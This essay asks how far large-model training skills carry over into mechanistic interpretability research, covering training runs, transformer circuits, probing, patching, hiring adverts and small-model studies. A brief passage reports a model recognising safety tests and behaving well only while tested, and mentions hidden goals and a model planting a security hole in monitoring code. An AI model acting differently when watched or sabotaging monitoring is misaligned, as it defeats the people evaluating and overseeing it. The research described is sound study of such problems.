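# How far large-model training skills transfer into mechanistic interpretability research

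## Model training and mechanistic interpretability as kinds of work

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Researchers usually start with a finished model, record the numbers it produces between input and output, and use them to try to work out what procedure the model carries out. Engineers who train large models start with random parameters and terabytes of text, and run hundreds or thousands of processors for weeks to adjust the parameters until the model predicts text well. Many interpretability researchers doubt that much skill at training carries over into interpretability, although both groups handle the same models and often work for the same companies.

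### A week on a large training run

A large language model learns by predicting the next token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Training lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of this work at Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models and datasets. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 graphics processors (GPUs) for nearly a month.

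Much of the work came before the main run. The team ran more than 100 ablations, which are short trial runs that each change one thing. Ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Data preparation also takes a lot of work. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, treats it as a distributed-systems problem to be solved before the first training step. Engineers convert the text to tokens, mix the sources in fixed proportions, and record every setting so that each machine can reproduce the same batches. They then run a sweep, a set of short runs at different learning rates, to choose how far each update moves the parameters. The sweep is worth its few hundred steps because a bad learning rate can ruin a full-scale run within ten updates.

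Once a run starts, things break, and Foreman describes it as something "you babysit for weeks". The processors work in lockstep, so one failure stops them all. By Foreman's figures, Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs. *LLM360 K2* (2025), on the training of a 65-billion-parameter model, reports hardware problems almost every week on only 480 GPUs. The loss can also jump without warning. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes handling these spikes by skipping the affected update, returning its data to later batches, and lowering the learning rate if the problem persisted. Some runs fail completely. Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model did so within 14 steps under each of three optimisers, the rules that turn errors into parameter updates.

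People used to monitor and restart training runs mostly by hand. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes developers taking turns on call to restart interrupted jobs. One night in May 2026, Argonne's software restarted a job unattended. The job stopped producing output after step 37, a watchdog program killed it 30 minutes later, and a script replaced a suspect machine and relaunched the job. This part of training experience is therefore losing some of its value even within training.

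Other training problems still require human reasoning. Around the trillion-token mark, SmolLM3 scored below the level its smaller predecessor had reached at the same stage, although the loss curve looked healthy. The team had already tested every change of architecture and data. The most obvious remaining possible cause was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weight matrices across GPUs and which the smaller model had not needed. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. The cause was a random seed shared across the GPUs, which made separate parts of the model start from correlated values. The team corrected the seeding and restarted the run. Cases like this count against a sharp line between model training and careful hypothesis testing, because the engineers formed a guess and built an experiment to isolate it.

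### Inside a transformer

Today's language models nearly all share one basic design, the transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the one-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face used for its trials, the list has 2,048 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 16 in that model, and each layer adds to it in two steps. Leaving out some rescaling, these are:

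x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The running total is called the residual stream. Following earlier work on transformer circuits, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes it as the main channel of communication between layers.

Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Each layer of the trial model has 32 attention heads, each of which computes a query, a key and a value at every position. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, then outputs a mixture of the values, weighted towards the best matches. Some heads have recognisable functions. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a 2019 analysis of BERT, an early language model, in which Clark and colleagues found separate heads that linked verbs to their direct objects and nouns to their determiners, with over 75% accuracy.

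The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Some researchers regard these layers as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the input retrieves associated content. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) surveys attempts to find and edit particular facts in them. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

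Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. They change with every input, while parameters stay fixed once training ends. Interpretability researchers spend most of their time on activations.

### A week on an interpretability project

*How I Think About My Research Process*, an essay by a researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers, divides a project into exploring, understanding and distilling. Suppose a researcher studies one small behaviour, such as a model completing "The Louvre is in the city of" with "Paris". The researcher might first guess that an MLP layer supplies the location when the model processes "Louvre", and that a later attention head carries it to the end of the sentence.

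The researcher can explore the guess quickly with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) names the residual stream as the most common target for linear probes. The researcher would collect residual-stream vectors for a few hundred landmarks and fit a score of the form w · x + b for each city. If the probe fails at layer 2 and succeeds at layer 6, the location has become easy to read from the activations somewhere between those layers. The vector w is then a candidate for a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction among its activations. (A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.) A successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

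Activation patching addresses that gap. The researcher replaces an activation with one from another input and checks whether the behaviour changes. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) counts it among the foundational techniques of the field. In the example, the second prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher stores the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt, and substitutes one stored activation partway through. Let d be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The effect of the patch is

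(d after patching − d for Colosseum) / (d for Louvre − d for Colosseum).

An effect of zero means the patch did nothing, and one means it moved the answer all the way. If d is 4 for the Louvre, −4 for the Colosseum and 2 after patching, the effect is 0.75. The researcher repeats this for other components and looks for a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that the aim is to find the smallest such set.

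The researcher then tries to disprove the guess. The patched activation might carry only "France", with the model filling in the capital by default. To test this, the researcher can patch the activation from a landmark in Lyon into the Colosseum prompt. If the answer becomes "Paris", the original guess was wrong and the researcher goes back a step. If the researcher wants to use the circuit, for example to correct the model's mistakes, the comparison also needs a baseline. This is a simpler method, such as rewording the prompt, that the new one must beat to be worth using.

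The two weeks differ most in how much compute an experiment takes. Patching each head of the trial model in turn takes 512 passes over a short prompt, and the model fits on one GPU. A single training ablation of the same model took Hugging Face about a day and a half on eight GPUs. The interpretability researcher can therefore try many more ideas, but has no loss curve to show whether the work is going well.

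### Five skills

"Training experience" covers several different abilities, and there is no reason to expect them all to transfer equally.

Distributed engineering means running computation and data pipelines across many machines. For example, when tens of thousands of processes load the same software at once, they overload a supercomputer's shared file system. Foreman's solution is to copy the software to a few machines, which each pass it on to others. This method prepared 4,096 machines in 751 seconds.

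Optimisation knowledge means knowing how learning rates, initialisation, batch size and regularisation affect a training run. Hugging Face trained its trial model at four learning rates. At 0.05 the loss shot up and never recovered, at 0.0001 the model learned slowly, and the two rates in between worked well. Some of this knowledge consists of rules. For example, the random variation in an update is proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size, so an engineer who makes the batch k times larger can multiply the learning rate by about √k.

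Architecture knowledge means knowing in detail how a transformer is built. For example, many models save memory by having several attention heads share keys and values. The trial model has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Patching one of those keys affects all four heads, and a researcher who doesn't know this may attribute the effect to the wrong head.

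Benchmark discipline means comparing a method with strong, well-tuned simple alternatives. Inventors of new optimisers have often claimed that their methods train models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone could double its speed in a recipe that many of those comparisons had used. Against a properly tuned AdamW, the best rivals were 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Good tuning takes a lot of work, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that a fair AdamW baseline requires.

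Metric-driven judgement is choosing what to do next by whether it improves a measured score. Hugging Face calls its version "derisking", which means changing nothing until a test shows that the change helps. The SmolLM3 team followed published advice and began with 25% code in the training data, but English benchmark scores fell, so they cut the share to 10%. They could make that decision without knowing why the extra code did harm, which is what an interpretability researcher would have been trying to find out.

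### The view, its rival, and three questions

The strong form of the doubt about training experience is that having trained large models adds almost nothing to a person's interpretability research. The weak form is that it helps, but less than reverse-engineering habits, linear algebra and careful hypothesis testing do. Both rest on the claims that interpretability research starts with a model that is already trained, that many of its experiments fit on one machine, and that its hardest step is deciding between explanations that all fit the data so far.

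The strong form would be false if even one of the five skills proved essential to an important type of interpretability work. The weak form is harder to test because it is a comparison. The success of a researcher who once trained large models is poor evidence against it, since spending the same years on small interpretability projects might have helped more.

The opposing view is that scale has made engineering the bottleneck. *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) argues this from the perspective of Anthropic, a company that trains large models. The post acknowledges that the team's early papers needed relatively little engineering. But when the team later used sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations in terms of a large learned dictionary) to extract features from a small transformer, it had 100 terabytes of activations to shuffle, and a method that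 made every job read all of the data had become a major problem.

This is good evidence that distributed engineering matters for that type of project, but weaker evidence that training experience as a whole does. The post is a recruitment notice from June 2024, and it describes the shuffling problem as neither novel nor cutting-edge. The team adapted a solution from another company's blog, which an engineer who had never trained a language model could have done. Anthropic was looking for generalists who could build pipelines, run machine-learning experiments and optimise GPU use.

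People who disagree about this are often answering different questions. Some are asking what a newcomer needs to enter the field, which is whatever a first useful project requires. Others are asking what a researcher needs to excel, which could include abilities that beginners lack and courses don't teach. Still others are asking what a team needs, in which case one person may be able to supply a skill for everyone.

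A tutorial that runs on one GPU shows that a beginner needs little compute, but it doesn't show what the best researchers know. A job advertisement shows only what one team lacked at the time. When Anthropic's interpretability team published its post, it had 18 members, whose backgrounds included neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics and software engineering, and it wanted at least five senior engineers. A group with that many scientists may well gain more from hiring another engineer than another physicist, even if most of its members never learn to manage a cluster.

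## What researchers and employers say the work requires

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, advised newcomers in September 2025 to study for at most a month (about 200 working hours) before starting research. His advice is for people who already know basic Python and some machine learning, and it doesn't require them to train a large model at any stage. After the initial study, he recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, then sprints of one to two weeks, the best of which grow into full projects.

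### The first month

Nanda wants beginners to be able to code four techniques on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards: linear probes, activation patching, finding the passages of text that most strongly activate some part of the model, and using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For the last, they only have to write code that uses an SAE somebody else has trained. He also steers them away from projects that need a lot of compute.

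One of his exercises gives a good idea of the level. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 Small, and records the residual stream at a middle layer. The difference between the two averages is called a steering vector:

v = mean(happy activations) − mean(sad activations)

While GPT-2 Small writes, the learner adds αv to each residual-stream vector at that layer and asks another language model to rate how happy the text sounds. If the method works, the ratings go up. Activations at the first token of a prompt are often abnormally large, so the learner should leave them out of the averages. The effect also depends heavily on the strength α, so the learner has to try several values. An engineer who has run learning-rate sweeps would immediately recognise this second problem, but a beginner is at little disadvantage because each trial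 takes so little compute.

Nanda sorts research skills by how soon people find out whether they have used them well. That takes minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, weeks for deciding which experiment to do next, and months for coming up with good ideas. He tells beginners to practise the skills with the fastest feedback first. He also advises them to aim for a new plot every few minutes while exploring, and to stop and think of alternatives before any experiment that would take more than half an hour. Hugging Face's training ablations, at a day and a half each, are extremely slow by that standard.

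Nanda stresses scepticism more than any other habit. He says beginners should assume that every result is false until they have shown otherwise, and be most suspicious of the exciting ones. Before testing a hypothesis, they should spend five minutes listing ways it could be wrong. He applies this to his own work, and says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

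He adds that researchers from other fields, which would include people who have trained large models, should expect to relearn some of their instincts, although he hopes they will learn faster than other beginners. He doesn't say which instincts. Judging a method by its metrics is plausibly one of them, because he describes nearly all machine-learning research as an effort to make a number go up without explaining why the method works.

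Nanda also cautions that while a month spent learning the basics prepares people for independent research and often for academic laboratories, most industry laboratories require much stronger engineering skills. Their researchers share a large, complicated codebase with hundreds of colleagues, and learning to work in one takes far longer than a month. He says weak engineering is among the most common reasons his own team rejects researchers who otherwise look promising.

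Nanda concedes that strong engineering matters, by which he means navigating a big codebase, writing code that other people can maintain, and designing complex software. People can learn all of that without ever training a model, so he isn't quite conceding that training experience matters. One reader replied to him that fine-tuning models on several GPUs at once gives people tacit knowledge that industry employers want. That seems likely, but the reader offered no examples.

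### Linear algebra and the transformer

Nanda and Smith, in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, had already given a shorter list of what newcomers should know. They put linear algebra first, followed by basic probability, the calculus behind training, Python, and PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks. They think most people wildly overestimate the core skills required. In his 2025 advice, Nanda keeps the same order and calls linear algebra by far the most valuable mathematics to learn.

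Much of what Nanda and Smith want readers to absorb concerns the idea of a basis, the set of directions in which somebody writes down a vector's coordinates. Suppose that one layer writes a vector x to the residual stream, and that a later layer reads it by multiplying it by a matrix W. Now rotate every vector in the stream with a matrix R, and replace W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ undoes the rotation. Leaving out rescaling, the later layer computes

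(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx,

which is what it computed before. All the coordinates have changed and the model behaves identically. So the individual entries of x needn't mean anything. A researcher who looks for a meaning in entry 731 may find none, even though a direction that mixes hundreds of entries carries a clear one. Engineers who train models multiply the same matrices every day, but they can usually ignore this question because the loss is the same in either basis.

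Nanda and Smith also say that the need to understand a model's architecture deeply is probably the biggest difference between interpretability and ordinary machine learning, where people can often treat the model as a black box. They think anyone who can complete a notebook of unfinished GPT-2 code so that it passes the automatic checks basically understands the transformer. Somebody who has built large models would have only a small head start, since other people can catch up with a few tutorials, though they would still have to learn the details of newer designs, such as the shared keys and values in Hugging Face's trial model.

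Optimisation is a small part of both lists. Newcomers need to know what a gradient is and how the chain rule produces one, and Nanda's later advice includes optimisation among several secondary topics in mathematics. He also mentions poorly chosen settings as a source of subtle bugs. Neither list includes practice in training models at scale.

### What Anthropic has advertised for

In its 2024 appeal for engineers, Anthropic said it expected engineering to become a major bottleneck in its interpretability research. Some early papers, including one on the mathematics of transformer circuits and one on toy models of superposition, had needed little engineering. The team wanted generalists because its members often switch between research and engineering. They test an idea with whatever code is good enough, and build better infrastructure only if the idea shows promise.

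Strad, a recent graduate, drew a similar lesson from the roundtable video that accompanied the appeal. Strad wrote in a summary that the team valued people who could judge which code they would throw away after one experiment and which they would reuse for years, and that it preferred people who could do a range of engineering and science to specialists in one narrow area.

Anthropic didn't include training language models among the backgrounds it listed for its 18 members. This suggests that the work may not require that experience, but the list is explicitly partial and gives no numbers, so some of the software engineers may have been training engineers before.

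Chris Olah, who leads research on the team, gave a similar description in 2023. He wrote that most members had come from careers in other fields, and that he wanted applicants with deep experience of science or engineering who had also engaged seriously with interpretability, for example by replicating a published result. His opinion carries some weight, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits him in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) with one of the first systematic attempts to understand how AI models work internally.

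Job adverts are more specific. Anthropic's advert for *Research Engineer, Interpretability* dates from April 2024, and the company had rewritten it by January 2026 and again by April 2026. Its January 2026 advert for *Research Scientist, Interpretability* describes the other main job on the team.

| Advert | Core qualifications | Preferred experience |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer, April 2024 | Significant software engineering experience; Python; a wish to learn about interpretability | Large-scale machine-learning systems; GPUs, PyTorch or operating-system internals; language modelling; reinforcement learning; large data pipelines |
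| Research engineer, January 2026 | 5–10 or more years of building software; Python; some experience of empirical AI research | Large distributed systems; code that lets colleagues run experiments quickly; language modelling; GPUs or PyTorch |
| Research engineer, April 2026 | 5–10 or more years of building software; Python; curiosity about interpretability, but no research experience | Large distributed systems; transformer fundamentals; memory use, parallelism and inference speed; PyTorch or JAX; building tools for researchers |
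| Research scientist, January 2026 | A strong research record in any field; some work on interpretability; Python; clear communication | None listed |

Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet all of these qualifications. It asks scientists for a research record, which can come from any field, and engineers for years of software experience. Experience with large machine-learning systems is an advantage for engineers, but Anthropic doesn't ask scientists for it. The two jobs overlap, because Anthropic says that everyone on the team writes code, designs experiments and interprets the results. In January 2026 both jobs had a salary range of $315,000 to $560,000.

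In its 2024 advert for engineers, Anthropic said that superposition, the main obstacle to understanding language models, had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge". In January 2026 Anthropic asked for engineers with some experience of empirical AI research. By April it had dropped that request and said that engineering and infrastructure had become a bottleneck, which it had only predicted in 2024.

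The April version also contains the most direct claim by any employer that training experience transfers. Anthropic tells engineers who have never worked on interpretability that training its dictionary models, which include SAEs, "looks a lot like model pretraining". Both involve keeping training jobs stable and fast across thousands of chips. An engineer from a team like SmolLM3's could do this work with little retraining, and would bring knowledge of optimisation as well as distributed engineering.

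But the same advert also describes work for which training experience is less relevant. Anthropic has its own inference system, the software that runs finished models, because researchers need to edit activations partway through a computation. Engineers who serve chatbots to millions of users would know more about such systems than engineers who only train models. In August 2026 Anthropic was also hiring for a new infrastructure effort to give interpretability researchers secure and convenient access to frontier models. That job involves security and privacy at least as much as machine learning.

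Anthropic's needs may not be typical, since few interpretability teams work inside a company that trains frontier models. One sign of demand elsewhere is *Research engineer / scientist (contract)*, a March 2026 notice for experienced machine-learning engineers to help finish interpretability papers before a conference deadline. The work included interpreting models during training and designing architectures that are easier to interpret, and training experience ought to help with both. But the notice is weak evidence, because the text is an AI-generated summary that doesn't name the employer.

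### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Which skills are useful also depends on a team's goal, and Nanda's team has changed its goal. For years it pursued ambitious reverse engineering, which aims at a nearly complete account of how a model works. Nanda now considers the complete version basically doomed. He thinks models have some high-level structure that people can understand, along with a very long tail of minor rules of thumb that nobody will ever finish cataloguing.

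In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda traces the change partly to his team's experience with SAEs, which it spent most of 2024 studying. At first the team judged SAEs by how well they could reconstruct a model's activations in an interpretable way, which gave the researchers a number to improve. Nanda doubts that he learned much in those months. The team made progress when it started asking what SAEs could be used for. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but they performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

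Nanda's other example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to behave perfectly, but it had become much better than earlier models at detecting when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations while it ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could measure its behavior again. Nanda points out that years of work on complete reverse engineering contributed nothing to this.

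The mathematics of these edits is the same as in the beginner's exercise with happy and sad prompts. Making them on a production model takes much more engineering, and Anthropic's list of projects for its research engineers includes a system that applies them at scale. Once engineers have built the system, though, any researcher on the team can use it.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team posted just before the talk, describes the team's current approach. The team works on problems it considers essential to making artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) go well, chooses those that suit its members' abilities, and checks its progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is something researchers can measure today that stands in for an aim they can't measure yet. For example, a researcher who hopes to uncover hidden goals in future models can try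 to find the goal of a model organism, a model that colleagues have trained to have one.

Nanda recommends exploring freely for about two weeks, then finding a proxy task to check whether the discovery is true and useful. The team also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or fitting a probe, and to develop more complicated ones only if those fail. Nanda particularly likes probes, and told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that they are boring but actually work.

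This shift brings interpretability closer to model training in some ways. Researchers need benchmark discipline, because a new method has to beat a well-tuned probe to be worth attention. Anyone who has seen new optimisers lose their advantage when compared with a properly tuned AdamW already knows why strong baselines matter. Judgement based on metrics also becomes more valuable, but the team's experience in 2024 shows its limits. The researchers could optimise the reconstruction score but learned little from doing so, because a better score didn't mean that anyone could do more with the SAE. Choosing a good proxy task requires understanding the problem, which doesn't come from practice at raising scores.

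In other ways the shift makes training experience less useful. A team that tries a probe first will train fewer SAEs, so it has less need for people who can run large training jobs. Nanda also argues that interpretability researchers have an advantage in investigating why a model did something strange, because they know how many confounding factors can mislead them. If a model puts a security hole in important monitoring code, for example, someone has to find out whether it was confused or malicious and make a case that will convince sceptical colleagues. This requires careful hypothesis testing, even if the investigator never looks at an activation.

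Nanda also no longer recommends studying toy models trained on simple algorithms, although he made his name partly with such work. He thinks researchers have already shown that some of these models are interpretable, and he doubts that further details about them will generalise to real language models. He is also unenthusiastic about finding another circuit unless it reveals something deeper about the model. On this view, skill at patient reverse engineering, a traditional part of interpretability work, matters less than it used to.

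Other researchers disagree. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, will be useful. If that is right, requiring every project to show results on a proxy task within weeks would end the best projects early. A member of OpenAI's interpretability team, giving a personal opinion, has argued for keeping the ambitious goal. In January 2026, Anthropic still told applicants that its overall goal was a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. The disagreement is about how often curiosity-driven research becomes useful only much later, and three years of work on SAEs is not enough evidence to settle it.

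### Advice, adverts and incentives

Nanda's advice to spend a month on the basics is meant for beginners, so it is compatible with Anthropic's requirement of five to ten years of software experience for experienced staff. Someone could follow all his advice, write a good paper, and still not get a job on his team because their code wasn't good enough.

Nanda and Anthropic were also both recruiting. Nanda's advice opens with an invitation to apply to his stream at MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, and he benefits from a large pool of applicants who believe they can learn quickly. Anthropic was competing for engineers who had other well-paid options, so it had a reason to tell them that they were the bottleneck and that their skills would transfer.

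For that reason, the most credible statements are those that go against the speaker's interest. Nanda would attract more applicants if he didn't mention how many promising researchers his team rejects for weak engineering. Anthropic's statements about bottlenecks go less against its interest, but the company has backed them with high salaries for at least two years, which it would be unlikely to do if it didn't believe them.

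This evidence comes from few independent sources. Nanda wrote or co-wrote both lists of prerequisites, gave the talk on the pragmatic turn, and wrote *How I Think About My Research Process*. The appeal and adverts all come from Anthropic. None of these sources compares people who have trained large models with people who haven't, so they can show what employers believe but not whether they are right.

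Even taken at face value, the adverts emphasise software engineering more than model training. A pretraining engineer would suit Anthropic's April 2026 advert very well, but so would someone with ten years' experience building databases who was comfortable in Python and had become curious about how transformers work.

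## Small-model studies and the skills they used

Unlike job adverts, which show what employers think interpretability research requires, published studies show what researchers did. The case for linear algebra, reverse engineering and small models rests largely on four papers published between December 2021 and January 2023. Three analyse networks far smaller than any useful language model, and the other follows up one of their findings in much larger models.

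### An attention head as two matrices

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, had 96 layers, each with an MLP. The researchers also ignored rescaling and a few other details they considered superficial.

Their main step was to rewrite attention. Programmers usually describe it in the form that runs fastest, and Elhage and colleagues wanted an equivalent form that people could read. Let xⱼ be the residual-stream vector at position j, and let Aᵢⱼ be the weight that a head at position i gives to position j. The head multiplies each xⱼ by a matrix V to get a value, mixes the values according to the weights, and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix O. Its output at position i is therefore

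O(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (OV) xⱼ.

O and V always act together, so a researcher can treat their product, the output-value matrix OV, as a single object. This matrix determines what the head copies from a position it attends to.

The weights come from queries and keys, which the head makes with two more matrices, Q and K. Leaving out a constant, the score that position i gives to position j is

(Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ,

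and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Again only the product matters. The query-key matrix QᵀK determines where the head attends.

This step requires an exact understanding of attention and some linear algebra. People who have built transformers know all four matrices but have good reason not to multiply them together, since the products are much larger. If the residual stream has 2,048 entries and the head works in 64 dimensions, O and V together contain about 262,000 numbers, while OV contains about 4.2 million. Elhage and colleagues note that running a model with these products would be horribly inefficient.

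The researchers then expressed the matrices in terms of tokens. If E turns tokens into vectors and U turns vectors into output scores, the matrix U(OV)E shows how attending to any token changes the score of any output token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers searched for the largest entries and found patterns such as "keep … in mind", in which a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the score of "mind".

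The algebra also explains an odd kind of mistake. Suppose one head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The query-key matrix makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", but the output-value matrix's output depends only on "keep", so the head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models.

Most heads in these models seemed mainly to copy tokens. To measure this, the researchers used eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it doesn't rotate. A positive eigenvalue of U(OV)E means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own scores. Random matrices have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, but the positive ones clearly dominated in 10 of the 12 heads in one model. The researchers cautioned that this isn't proof of copying, since a head's matrix can have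 only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens the head attends to.

### How two heads make an induction head

A two-layer model can do something that a one-layer model can't, because attention heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursleys", which the model splits into "Durs" and "leys", and "Durs" has just appeared again.

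In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. If P is its output-value matrix, the residual stream at position j now contains xⱼ + Pxⱼ₋₁. An induction head in layer 2 makes its keys from this sum. Leaving out changes to the query, its score is

xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)(xⱼ + Pxⱼ₋₁) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ + xᵢᵀ(QᵀKP)xⱼ₋₁.

The term with xⱼ₋₁ compares the current token with the token before position j. If QᵀKP gives high scores to matching tokens, the head at the new "Durs" attends to the position that follows the old "Durs", which holds "leys". The head's output-value matrix then copies that token, which raises the score of "leys". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training.

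Elhage and colleagues used that fact to design a hard test. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so ordinary language statistics were useless. The induction heads still attended to the tokens that would come next. They also had strongly positive eigenvalues in both of the matrices that should match or copy under the theory. The researchers worked out what must be true if the explanation was right and chose an input on which most rival explanations would fail, without using a benchmark score.

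The paper also contains an instructive mistake in linear algebra. To measure how strongly two heads interact, the researchers wanted the Frobenius norm of a product of matrices, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their software reordered the product to save time. Reordering is safe when computing eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm, since AB can be zero when BA isn't. As a result, one diagram did not show that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The researchers later published a correction, which left their basic account of induction heads unchanged.

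### Induction heads during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, investigated whether induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, and tracked it in 34 transformers.

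In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between early and late tokens in a passage jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as it does early on. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

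Anyone monitoring the run could have seen the bump in the loss curve, but the curve alone wouldn't have explained it. Olsson and colleagues checked that the bump didn't coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each update). This check is simple, but it requires knowing what else could cause a sudden change in a training run.

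They then altered the architecture. In their modified models, a head mixes each key with the one before it:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1. A head can now identify the token after an earlier match without help from another layer. If induction heads cause most in-context learning, one-layer models with this change should acquire it, and deeper models might acquire it sooner. Both things happened. The experiment needed architecture knowledge to design and training runs to carry out, so it is less purely a matter of reading finished weights than the 2021 paper was.

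Finally, the researchers removed heads from the small models one at a time. In models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They couldn't repeat this experiment on their largest models, and for some of those they had only 15 snapshots from all of training. They therefore called the evidence for large models correlational, and acknowledged that something else forming at the same time, such as a general ability to combine layers, could explain both changes.

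Later work has filled part of that gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports switching off every induction head in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On an artificial sequence-prediction task, the two smaller models' performance fell to chance, while the largest model's dropped substantially but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. This is causal evidence in real language models, although an artificial task can't show how much of their general in-context learning depends on induction heads.

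In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied why induction heads form. They proved that when a simplified transformer is trained on a very simple task, its parameters stay within a 19-dimensional part of parameter space. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the input length. Their work concerns optimisation, but it uses mathematics and small experiments rather than experience of large training runs.

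### Two features in one dimension

The 2021 paper left out MLP layers partly because its authors had made little progress with them. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so examining them one by one explains little. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied the possibility that neurons do this because the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

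They trained very small networks to compress a list of features x and then reconstruct it. A matrix W squeezes the features into fewer dimensions, and its transpose Wᵀ expands them again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a set of constants that the network learns. Training makes x′ as close to x as possible.

Two features and one dimension are enough to show why superposition can help. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the network stores the single number x₁ − x₂ and outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

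| Features (x₁, x₂) | Probability | Stored number | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

Recovery fails only when both features are active, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other gives a squared error of 1 whenever the dropped feature is active, or p on average. If p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with superposition and 0.05 with one feature dropped.

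A careful researcher would give the alternative its best settings. With b chosen well, the network could always output p for the dropped feature, which reduces the loss to p(1 − p), or 0.0475. Superposition still has a much lower loss, but this advantage disappears when features are active often, because they then interfere with each other too much.

This trick requires the ReLU. Without it, the input (1, 0) would produce (1, −1), and the expected error would be 2p, twice the expected error from dropping a feature. The trick therefore gives a linear network no advantage.

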